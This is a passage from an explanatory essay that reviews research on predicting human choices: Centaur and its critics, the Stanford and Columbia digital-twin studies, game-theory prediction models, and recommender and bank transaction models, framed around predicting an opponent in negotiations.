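Much of the published criticism concerns Centaur's value to psychology, and someone who only wants to predict an opponent can ignore a good deal of it. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, told The New York Times that prediction was "a red herring", and Gary Lupyan, another cognitive scientist, told the paper that the goal was understanding. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur is heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. Serious theories of memory rule out some behaviour, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Orr and colleagues expect that Centaur could learn to predict such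 impossible behaviour as easily as real behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions the inference that a model that matches people's behaviour also matches how they think.

Binz agreed, telling The New York Times that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hopes it will serve as a benchmark for theories.

The seller of a flat doesn't need a theory of the buyer's mind to predict what the buyer will do, just as Shannon's machine predicted its opponents' choices without one. A theory is still useful in practice because it gives its user some idea of when a prediction will fail, while Centaur produces a probability whether or not the situation resembles anything in its training data.

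Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven, and the researchers could prompt it to give a reaction time of 1 millisecond. These figures come from a news story in *Science*, O'Grady (2025), *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, as quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025). In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition.

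People's limits affect their choices in negotiations, even though few negotiations require reciting digits. A buyer may forget the second of six counter-offers, or accept a price because it is late and they are tired. A model without those limits could mispredict such choices, and the tests are a good reason to distrust Centaur in situations far from its training data.

#### Shortcuts

Other critics suspect that Centaur barely uses the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suggested that it might rely on patterns in the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted, and on two when only the person's button presses were left.

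Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the letter J. They argue that a model that understood this would have predicted J every time. Centaur kept predicting fairly normal behaviour, and again beat the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's creators had not answered the site's questions about the study by publication.

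This result is less damning for a predictor than it sounds. The text still contained the real participant's choices, which showed that the participant was not pressing J every time, so ignoring the instruction to press J was correct. More generally, exploiting someone's habits is a good way to beat them, as Shannon's machine showed, but habits formed under one set of rules may not survive a change in the rules.

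Centaur also did worse in all of Liu and Ding's altered conditions than with the full text, so it must use some of the information those conditions left out. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more closely by training fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. They kept the layout of the text and the person's choices but replaced what the person saw and won with placeholders. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and left them below chance. Shuffling the rounds made a difference in a task where earlier answers determined what came next, but not in one where each round was independent. These results are strong evidence that such models do more than continue a sequence of button presses.

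#### Letting the model play by itself

Namazova and colleagues raise the objection that should worry an opponent most. In the tests described so far, the model's input always contains the person's actual previous choices, so a wrong prediction in one round doesn't affect the next. Namazova and colleagues instead had Centaur play by itself, with its own previous choices as input.

A rule can predict a person's next choice well from their previous ones but fail to reproduce their behavior on its own. If someone presses one button for 50 rounds and then the other for 50, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the rule instead generated each choice from its own previous one, it would never switch buttons.

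Namazova and colleagues used a task much like this. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped without warning. People and animals usually change over after several rounds. Centaur's shift was weak on average. In some runs it never switched, and in others it wavered between the two machines as if choosing at random. Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting the next choice but came closer to the expected switch. (The comparison here was with a standard computer model of learning and not with human players.)

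Namazova and colleagues found similar problems in other tasks. In the two-machine task from the preprint, people explore more when they have six free presses than when they have one, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on the same task and reported that its average score was close to people's (54.12 for Centaur, 52.78 for people) and that it had a similar tendency to try uncertain options. Different patterns of play can produce similar scores, but the two findings about exploration are hard to reconcile. Namazova and colleagues also tried the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101 and requires people to discover a sorting rule that changes without notice. A specialised model did better than Centaur both at predicting people and at behaving like them.

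An opponent who sees every real move and only wants to predict the next one can tolerate some of this, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to plan ahead. A seller deciding whether to refuse an offer on Monday needs to predict what the buyer would do on Tuesday and then on Friday, which means feeding the model's own predictions back into it.

Average scores also hide how well a model predicts when someone will change their behavior, and these tend to be the most valuable predictions. A seller profits little from predicting that a buyer who has refused five times will refuse again, and more from predicting when the buyer will give in.

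### More data and smaller models

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants, about three and a half times as many people as Psych-101. The participants also vary more in age and nationality, and the dataset includes details about many of them.

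Those details were of little use. The team gave a range of general language models a short mock interview with each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers, where available. The effect on predictions of that person's choices ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It stayed small even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. A few personal facts therefore seem to add almost nothing to a record of someone's recent choices, at least for models not specially trained to use such facts. Park and colleagues' interviews contain far more about each person, although Centaur has been a relatively weak base for digital twins.

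Psych-201 also shows that the chatbots most people use predict human choices less well than the base models they are built from. AI companies first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to be a helpful assistant. This second stage made predictions worse in nearly every comparison, by 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In the Qwen family of models, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Assistants probably predict people less well because companies train them to give correct answers, and people often give wrong ones. Further training can also improve predictions, as it did for Centaur, which improved by 0.28 even on Psych-201 tasks outside its training data.

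Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. On this test, their eight main models typically assigned a probability of between 58% and 60% to the person's actual choice. Each doubling of the training data helped a little less than the last. They suggest that the models are close to a noise ceiling, where the only remaining error comes from randomness in people's behaviour that no model could predict, but they acknowledge that the training method might be the limit instead.

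On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the same eight models ranged from 36% to 45%, and the larger ones did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best model without the extra training, although all fourteen had done so on familiar experiments. This result gives some support to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), which disputes that such models are general at all.

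In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026), two of Centaur's creators, built a successor called CORE from a few old ideas in psychology. It stores associations in memory, lets them fade, and records only what it failed to predict. CORE has 452,608 parameters, roughly 150,000 times fewer than Centaur. Training used only transcripts of experiments and took about a day on one processor.

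Binz and Schulz tested CORE on 597,873 held-out choices and found that it predicted better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Its overall score works out to 64% for the person's actual choice, compared with 52% for Centaur. The comparison wasn't quite even, because CORE had trained on other participants from all of these studies and Centaur had trained on only some of the studies.

They also had CORE make choices by itself, a kind of test that Centaur had struggled with. CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects they checked from the original experiments with people. These included all 11 effects about exploration and 10 of 11 about learning from rewards, but only 7 of 12 in language and social judgment. One effect it did not reproduce is that adding an inferior third option can move shoppers from the cheaper product to the better one. Binz and Schulz think CORE fails on many such tasks because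 it has no information about the world outside the laboratory.

Almost anyone with suitable records can now afford to predict a person's next move in a familiar, repetitive task. Selling a flat is not repetitive and is unlike the tasks these models were trained on, so a large model's general knowledge probably still helps a lot in predicting a seller's choices.

### How people in general play a game

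Psych-101 mostly covers learning and individual decisions, with little direct conflict between players. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, studied strategic choice directly. They generated 2,416 games in which two players each pick one of two options and the payoffs depend on both picks. Each of 4,673 people played 20 games, every time against a different stranger and without learning the result, for a total of 93,460 decisions. The financial incentive was small, a bonus of up to 50 cents based on one randomly chosen game.

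Zhu and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict what share of people would choose each option in a game from its eight payoffs. They compared it with the main theories of how people play. The oldest is Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. Newer theories allow for people who make mistakes, dislike risk and think only a step or two ahead. The table gives each model's typical error on games outside its training data, calculated from the published squared errors. Completeness, Zhu and colleagues' own measure, runs from 0% for guessing to 100% for the neural network.

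| Model | Typical error in predicted share | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing 50% every time | 30 points | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 points | 24% |
| Best behavioural theory with fixed settings | 13 points | 86.5% |
| Interpretable model, two steps of reasoning | 10 points | 96% |
| Interpretable model, varying steps | 10 points | 97% |
| Neural network | 9 points | 100% |

Nash equilibrium has a larger error than guessing because it tends to predict that everyone will choose the same option, which rarely happens. Its completeness is still above zero because completeness depends only on how well its predictions rise and fall with people's choices.

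The neural network predicts well but doesn't show why people choose as they do. To find out, Zhu and colleagues put smaller networks inside an existing theory. In that theory, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × (EU(A) − EU(B))))

where EU is the payoff the player expects from an option, adjusted for dislike of risk, and η measures how reliably the player picks the better one. Suppose B pays 2 points more than A whatever the other player does. If η is 1, about 88% of people choose B. If η is 0.2, only 60% do. (These values of η are made up.)

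Older versions of the theory use the same η for every game. Zhu and colleagues used a network to set η from the payoffs, along with how error-prone players expect their opponents to be. With these changes and two steps of reasoning, the theory came close to matching the unrestricted network. People's ability to pick the better option depends heavily on the game. They do well when one outcome is both an equilibrium and the best result for both sides, and worse when payoffs vary a lot or the solution takes several steps of reasoning.

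People also took longer to choose in games that the model rated as more complex. In a second experiment, with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, people were also less sure of their choices in the games rated as more complex. The network trained on the first experiment predicted choices in the new games just as accurately.

Complexity therefore makes people somewhat harder to predict, even when they aren't trying to be. A confused player chooses more randomly, but unlike someone who randomizes on purpose, they may be losing money for no strategic benefit.

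All these predictions are of the share of people who make a given choice. About 39 people played each game, so chance would make even a model that knew the true share miss the observed share by 6 or 7 points. The network's error of 9 points therefore leaves little room for improvement. Individual players are harder to predict. The shares were typically about 30 points from an even split, so someone who knew every share and always predicted the majority choice would be right at most about 80% of the time, and only half the time in a game that split people evenly.

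Zhu and colleagues had 20 choices from each participant, which might have improved on this, but they modeled differences between games rather than between people. Their experiment also does not cover what happens once players start reacting to each other, which models that predict moves in live bargaining have to handle.

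## Simulations of specific people tested against their own answers

Centaur and similar models need a record of someone's recent choices. Landlords, employers and negotiators are more likely to have what the person has said in an interview, on a form or in a long email chain. Researchers build digital twins from this kind of material and can test a twin by asking the real person the same questions. A team based mainly at Stanford and another at Columbia have done this on a large scale, and their headline results seem to contradict each other.

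### Two hours of talk, then a test

In the summer of 2024, Park and colleagues had 1,052 American adults talk to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours each. It asked them to tell the story of their lives, then asked about family, work, health, money, religion, politics and dealings with the police. The script was a shortened version of one from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, so the team could not slant it towards the questions whose answers they would later try to predict. The AI added about 80 follow-up questions per interview, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

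Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The simulation is only a prompt, which gives Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, a person's transcript, survey answers or both, and asks it to predict how that person answered up to four other questions. The team removed the target answers from the survey data, and for the personality questionnaire they removed every item on the same trait.

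### How 85% became 73%

The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. This was the simulations' accuracy on the General Social Survey divided by how often participants repeated their own answers when retested, not the share of answers the simulations got right. With the current figures, predicting the most common answer for everyone scores about 75% on this scale (59.3 divided by 79.5), and random guessing scores 44%.

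In the November 2026 version, Park and colleagues report raw accuracy first, which they consider clearer. They also leave out 27 questions that the interview had more or less asked already, such as the participant's star sign, which follows from a date of birth. Leaving these out lowers the score of simulations built from interviews alone from 72.4% to 69.4%. The new version largely resolves a complaint by Peng and colleagues, the Columbia team, that nobody could fully judge the 2024 result without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the test.

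| What the predictor uses | Exact matches on 150 questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, after training on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

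Simulations given both the interview and the survey answers cover 13.5 of the 20.2 points between the modal baseline and retest agreement, or about two thirds. This is a real success at predicting individuals, and the two-thirds figure is much more informative than 85%.

The self-descriptions were paragraphs in which participants introduced themselves as they might to a stranger. Simulations based on them were no more accurate than simulations based on demographics.

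The 75.2% comes from Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model that the team trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. It scored 69.0% before this training. When the team trained it the same way but gave it only demographics, it scored 62.2%, so detailed information about the person added 13 percentage points.

Decision trees, a much older technique, did nearly as well. The team trained a set of trees for each question on about 840 other participants' answers, and these scored 72.6% using a person's demographics and other survey answers. With only 200 other people's answers the trees scored 69.8%, and with 25 they scored 57.6%, worse than the modal baseline. A company that has already asked thousands of customers a question may therefore not need a language model to predict the next customer's answer. The language model's advantage is that it can attempt a question nobody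 has answered yet.

Some caution is due because three of the authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before Simile existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They have not released the interviews, which would be very hard to anonymise, so outsiders can't fully repeat the main test.

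### What an interview gives away

The interviews sometimes contain the survey answers outright. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and mark the answers that were stated or implied in each. On average, it marked 10.5% of the answers as stated and 41.4% as either stated or implied. One participant had been on disability for about 17 years, so presumably had no supervisor at work. Another distrusted banks and used credit unions, which largely answers a question about confidence in banks.

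The transcripts stated or implied the answer to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes. Even when a transcript neither stated nor implied the answer, simulations built from interviews scored 5 points higher than those built from demographics. The team can't fully explain this remaining advantage.

Less than two hours of interview is also enough for prediction. When the team deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining text, equal to about 24 minutes of talk, gave roughly three quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographics. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy even less, to 68.7%, which suggests that what people said mattered more than how they said it. A few recorded phone calls could contain as much material as those 24 minutes,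 though probably on a narrower range of subjects.

Running the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer would not improve accuracy much. When the team ran the combined simulations twice for 200 participants, the two runs gave the same survey answer 95% of the time, while the participants themselves did so only 80% of the time. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from people's inconsistency and from mistakes the model makes every time.

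### Choices with money at stake

Survey answers are only indirectly useful to someone bargaining with the person who gave them. The economic games are more directly useful, because participants knew that their choices in one of the five, picked at random, would decide a bonus. In the dictator game, they divided $5 with another participant who had no say. In the trust game, one player could send up to $3 to another, who received three times that amount and decided how much to return. Everyone played both roles, which counted as separate games. In the public goods game, four people each had $4 and chose how much to put into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned $6 if both cooperated and $4 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $8 and the other $2.

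Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. They also calculated the correlation across people within each game.

| What the predictor uses | Average error | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 0.39 | none |
| The sample's average choice | 0.28 | none |
| Demographics | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 | 0.11 |
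| The same person, two weeks later | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The interview and some 200 survey answers had helped a lot with the survey questions, but in the games the error was slightly higher with them than with demographics alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. Training lowered the Qwen model's error to 0.24, but the trained model achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. The version with only demographics gave every participant the same answer in each game, and its error was 0.25, lower than that of any untrained simulation.

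The self-reports do slightly better on correlation, at 0.11 compared with 0.04, but 0.11 is still tiny. If choices and predictions both followed a bell curve, a predictor with that correlation would pick the more generous of two people 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even predicting from the participants' own choices two weeks earlier would be right only 64.5% of the time. People are inconsistent in these games. In the subsample of 200, they made exactly the same choice again just 53% of the time.

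Of the choices tested, returning money in the trust game is the closest to keeping a promise. For that choice, the combined simulations had a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.47 on the retest, so someone deciding whom to trust with money would learn very little from them.

This is most likely because the interviews weren't about this sort of choice. No interviewee said how they would play, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases (1% for the prisoner's dilemma). Park and colleagues suggest asking people how they would divide money in hypothetical cases, or adding records of what they actually do. Their result is good evidence that people's descriptions of their lives and opinions don't reveal choices like these, but much weaker evidence that these choices can't be predicted from any source.

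The simulations also erred consistently toward self-interest. Each dollar put into the common pot returned only 50 cents to the giver, so a player who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing. Participants put in 74% of their money on average, while the combined simulations put in 56%. Park and colleagues call this tendency hyper-rationality, a term they take from the Columbia team, and found that richer self-reports did not reduce it.

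The name is only loosely accurate. In the trust game, the second players returned 47% of the tripled sum on average, so each dollar sent brought back about $1.41 and sending everything was the most profitable choice. Participants sent 68% and the simulations only 52%, which by the same standard makes the simulations less rational than people in this game. The measure doesn't count errors in that direction, and the public goods game alone accounts for over four fifths of the combined simulations' score on it. Without any personal information, the model sent half in the trust game and gave half in the public goods game. The simulations seem to have stayed close to that default, which is timid in the trust game and selfish in the public goods game.

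An opponent could correct this sort of average error after seeing some real choices, just as the developer could subtract £10,000 from every predicted price, but such an adjustment would not improve a correlation of 0.11.

### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues' twins were based on Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each spent almost two and a half hours answering questions. More than half of the questions were about personality, and the rest included tests of reasoning, economic preferences, a pricing study and classic experiments on bias. In the dataset's first test, twins built from it scored 72%, or 88% of retest agreement. But that test did not compare them with twins built from demographics alone, and it relied on well-known experiments that might have been in the language model's training data.

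For the mega-study, 23 researchers designed 19 new studies and registered their plans in advance. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people from the original panel took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article, apply for a particular job or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. The twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

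| What the twin has | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On accuracy, the other 500 or so answers added 0.002 to the 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. They helped more with ranking. Using the same bell-curve conversion as before, a correlation of 0.197 picks the higher of two people 56.3% of the time, compared with 54.6% for demographics. (Twins with no personal data score above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

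Peng and colleagues tried to improve on this by swapping in GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and by training GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers. The best correlation they found was 0.232, from ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero. A summary a tenth as long as the full profile worked about as well.

The twins did better on questions about personality, conflict and people's use of technology than on questions about politics. They also did worse on questions where one answer makes a person look good, apparently because they tended to pick that answer. This weakness matters for bargaining, where the answer people give in public often differs from the one they would act on.

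Peng and colleagues also trained decision trees on other participants' full profiles and their answers to each new question. Even with data from 650 people, the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins matched trees trained on about 180 people, without having seen anyone's answer to the question. This suggests that the language model did reasonably well and that the main problem was the profile. Five hundred answers about personality, reasoning and preferences seem to reveal only a little about whether someone will share a given article.

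### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' errors and described five.

The twins were too similar to one another and too close to stereotypes. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed by an average of 0.132 from that of a twin built only from demographics, 0.175 from the answer the model gave with no personal data, and 0.252 from the real person's answer. Some of the gap between twin and person is unavoidable, because people's answers vary from day to day much more than a model's do. But a twin that reflected its person well should at least have differed more from the twin built only from demographics.

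Park and colleagues repeated this check on their own simulations and got a better result. Simulations built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a demographic prediction 69% of the time. Simulations built from short self-descriptions agreed more often with the demographic prediction (75%) than with the person (60%).

The third distortion is uneven accuracy. The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If this held generally, poorer and less educated people would be somewhat harder to predict. In the Stanford data, the accuracy gap between the best and worst predicted education groups was 6.9 points when the simulations used demographics and 2.7 points when they used interviews and surveys. The groups predicted worst also changed their own answers most over two weeks, so part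 of the gap may come from their inconsistency rather than from bias in the model.

The fourth is a set of opinions that seem to come from the model. Digital twins were more likely than the people they simulated to answer that others are fair and trustworthy. Their answers also showed less concern about technology and about targeted advertising as an intrusion on privacy. A company that used digital twins to find out whether its customers minded being tracked would underestimate their objections.

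The last is hyper-rationality, which in the Columbia studies mostly meant knowing too much. Twins gave perfect answers to factual questions that people often got wrong. They were also more likely than people were to say they would consider what a site would recommend next when choosing what to watch online. They failed to reproduce the effect of adding an inferior third option, which CORE had missed too, and the compromise effect, in which people tend to choose the middle option.

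Familiar experiments were an exception. In a classic study of defaults, the twins strongly favoured the default option, as people are known to do, but in a new study of the same effect they did not. Peng and colleagues think the model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic study. Success on a famous experiment is therefore poor evidence that a twin will predict behaviour in a new negotiation.

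A hyper-rational digital twin can protect or harm the person it simulates, depending on the situation. A seller who consults a buyer's twin with perfect market information may offer a lower price than the real buyer would have insisted on. In the ultimatum game, a twin that only maximizes money would accept almost any offer. A proposer who relied on it would offer too little, and the real person would reject the deal.

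### Why the two projects seem to disagree

The two accuracy figures, 72.8% and 0.748, look alike but can't be compared, because only the Columbia formula gives credit for near misses.

The correlations cause more confusion because they can be calculated across each person's answers or across people. In 2024, Park and colleagues reported only the first kind, but their latest figures include both for the same simulations. On the five personality traits, simulations built from interviews had a correlation of 0.83 within each person and 0.56 across people. In the economic games, the two figures were 0.48 and 0.11. The 0.48 mostly reflects that some games draw larger sums than others from nearly everyone.

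Even so, the choice of measure doesn't explain everything. On survey questions with ordered answers, the combined Stanford simulations had a correlation across people of 0.64, more than three times the Columbia average. (Park and colleagues used a formula that estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes and usually gives somewhat higher values, but not three times higher.)

The newer language model explains only part of the difference. Park and colleagues first ran their simulations on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and then on Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 72.8% for the combined simulations and from 56.2% to 60.4% for the demographic ones, so the gain from adding interviews and surveys stayed at about 12 points. For the games, simulations built from interviews had an error of 0.28 with both models.

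The questions themselves seem to matter most. The General Social Survey asks about facts and long-held attitudes, and a person's answers are closely related to one another. In the Stanford survey condition, a person's other answers stated or implied 55% of the answers that the model had to predict. Many of the Columbia studies asked people to react to something they had never seen before, and the profiles contained nothing as closely related to those reactions.

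The decision trees support this explanation, because they use no language model. They almost matched the best untrained simulations on the General Social Survey but did poorly on the Columbia outcomes. The Stanford games also support it. The team used the same people, interviews and language model for the games as for the survey, but the correlation across people fell to 0.11, below even the Columbia average. On this evidence, the projects' results mostly agree that a model can often infer what someone thinks from what they have said on related subjects, but does much worse when the person faces a new choice.

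### Beliefs people hold and how they would change

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study that tests a closely related difference. The researchers asked 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where). Each person filled in a questionnaire and explained their reasoning to a chatbot. Language models then read the conversation and attempted two tasks.

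The first task was to infer what the person already believed, such as whether more reliable technology would make them more or less willing to support cameras. The second was to predict their answers when the questionnaire changed the situation, for example if the police kept the footage for only two days and checked it only after a problem. Predictions in the second task counted as correct if they were within one point on a five-point scale, or two points on a ten-point scale.

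| What the predictor uses | Current beliefs | Answers after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 52% | 43% |
| The most common answer | 66% | 58% |
| The conversation (best system on each task) | 78% | 69% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 85% | 86% |

The best system closed about 62% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and retest agreement on current beliefs, but only 38% on answers after a change. These shares are rough because the retest figures come from 13 people.

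The models' main error was predicting that people's answers would stay the same. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether someone's answer would change only 49% of the time, but it got the direction of change right 89% of the time. Giving the models more of the conversation tended to improve their predictions of current beliefs but made almost no difference to their predictions of change.

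Conversations about one topic also did little to help GPT-4o infer a person's beliefs about another. It inferred current beliefs correctly 74.7% of the time from a conversation about the same topic, but only 58.6% of the time from the same person's conversation about a different topic, about the same as from demographics alone (58.5%). A landlord who has read years of a tenant's political posts may therefore learn very little about how the tenant would respond to a rent increase.

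A low average error can hide this kind of ignorance. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* describes a test in which models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and filled in a personality questionnaire as each of them. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the spread found in a large earlier survey. Two much smaller models did slightly better than GPT-4, at 0.47, without reading any posts, so beating the random scores doesn't show that the posts helped.

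Half of the people in this sample scored 4.25 or higher on openness, so guessing a high score for everyone would usually be close. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the sample and about 1.1 for the least open quarter, where drawing scores at random would have been more accurate. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better with the same posts. A lower average error would not be enough to show this, because a model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about unusual people.

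## Prediction from clicks, purchases and trading records

Two-hour interviews were little help in predicting how people would divide real money, probably because the interviews didn't cover anything similar. Banks, shops and websites record what millions of people actually choose, and they train models on those records to predict what each person will do next.

### From a history to a probability

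The code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed shows how a current recommender system works. One neural network turns a user's recent history, such as the posts they liked, replied to or shared, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the user. Another network turns each post into a list of the same length. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. To score how well a user and a post match, the system multiplies each number in the user's list by the number in the same position in the post's list, then adds up the results. If each list had two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.74 with a post at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9).

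This quick comparison produces a shortlist, and the system adds recent posts from accounts the user follows. A second model then uses the user's history to estimate, for each post, the probability of each of fifteen actions, including liking it, replying to it and blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for actions such as blocking, and ranks posts mainly by the total.

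Suppose the hypothetical weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block. A post with a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.1% of a block scores 0.15. Another post with chances of 6%, 4% and 0.5% scores 0.21 and appears higher in the feed, although the user is less likely to like it and five times as likely to block its author. The order of the feed therefore depends on what the company wants from its users as well as on what they will probably do.

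### How accurate the predictions are

Payment companies use similar methods. *TransactionGPT* (2025), from the research arm of Visa, takes a sequence of up to eight card payments and predicts the time, amount and recipient of the next one. Visa trained it on 100 million such sequences and tested it on 10 million from a later period. For restaurants, Visa used a separate set of longer sequences.

| What the model has to predict | TransactionGPT | Older neural recommender |
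|---|---|---|
| Type of business, out of about 800 | 50% | 33% |
| Exact business, out of 3 million | 33% | not tested |
| Exact restaurant, out of 500,000 | 14% | 12% |
| Restaurant, with 50 guesses | 46% | 39% |

The model named the right business out of three million a third of the time, but some of those predictions may have been easy because people go back to the same supermarket every week and pay the same phone company every month. Visa compared the model with other neural networks, not with the simple guess that a cardholder will return to the last place they paid, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from habit. For the restaurant test, Visa removed runs in which one restaurant accounted for more than 80% of the visits. Accuracy on that test was much lower and the gain over the older system was small, though the restaurant data also differed in other ways.

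Burakov (2026), in *EventGPT*, used a simpler baseline and a public dataset of 100,224 bank clients. One test was to predict which clients would make a certain kind of transaction for the first time in the next month. The score was the probability that the model ranks a random client who did so above a random client who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. EventGPT, a neural network, scored between 0.79 and 0.92 on five kinds of transaction. The baseline scored between 0.79 and 0.88. It was a Markov chain, here little more than a table of which kind of event tends to follow which, adjusted for how active the client has been. EventGPT was better on only two of the five. Over a wider set of 74 kinds of transaction, it did better on 48 and worse on 7, so it captures some patterns that the table misses, but a method not far removed from Shannon's machine achieves most of the improvement over guessing.

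A score of 0.92 is also weaker evidence about any one client than it seems. The five transactions were rare, with at most about 0.4% of clients making one in a given month. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width, then even with a score of 0.92 and a rate of 0.4%, only about one in seven of the top-ranked 1% of clients would make the transaction. The model would therefore be excellent for choosing which clients to send a leaflet, but a poor guide to dealing with any one of them in person.

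Burakov also tried to predict which clients would take up one of four bank products. A conventional model using 114 hand-built measures, such as counts and amounts of past transactions, scored 0.808, while one using EventGPT's summary of each client scored 0.787. Combining the two helped slightly.

Banks have much larger private models. *PRAGMA* (2026) describes one that Revolut uses for tasks including credit scoring, fraud detection and estimating how much a customer will be worth to the bank. According to *CADENCE* (2026), Revolut trained it on 24 billion events from 26 million users, but it only modestly improved predictions of whether a subscription payment would repeat the next month. Making the model a hundred times larger hardly changed the result. Most subscriptions presumably renew unless someone cancels them, which leaves a larger model little room to improve the predictions.

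Few of these predictions concern anything a customer would want to hide from an opponent. A bank's client might want to hide whether they are about to leave, since the bank has less reason to offer better terms to someone who will stay anyway. Burakov's model scored 0.93 at predicting which active clients would make no transactions in the coming month. Some of these clients probably hardly used their accounts to begin with.

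### The platform's part in the record

People mostly choose from what a system shows them, so a viewing history reflects the system's selections as well as their tastes. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, a paper from Netflix, Guo and Chen (2026) warn that raw views and clicks mix together the effects of a film's quality, the recommender's behaviour, the film's position on the screen and the size of its audience.

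Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate these influences using about two million American Netflix users and 7,000 titles. Most of the team worked for Netflix, which varies some of its recommendations at random to learn from the results. This variation helped them estimate what people would have watched if the system had shown them something else. They found that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it.

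Netflix recommends titles to users who are likely to watch them. The team compared the chance that such a user watches a recommended title with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference existed before any recommendation, because the users Netflix picked were already more interested in the title. Another 7% was the boost that a recommendation would give to anyone. The remaining 42% came from the recommendation's larger effect on the users Netflix picked.

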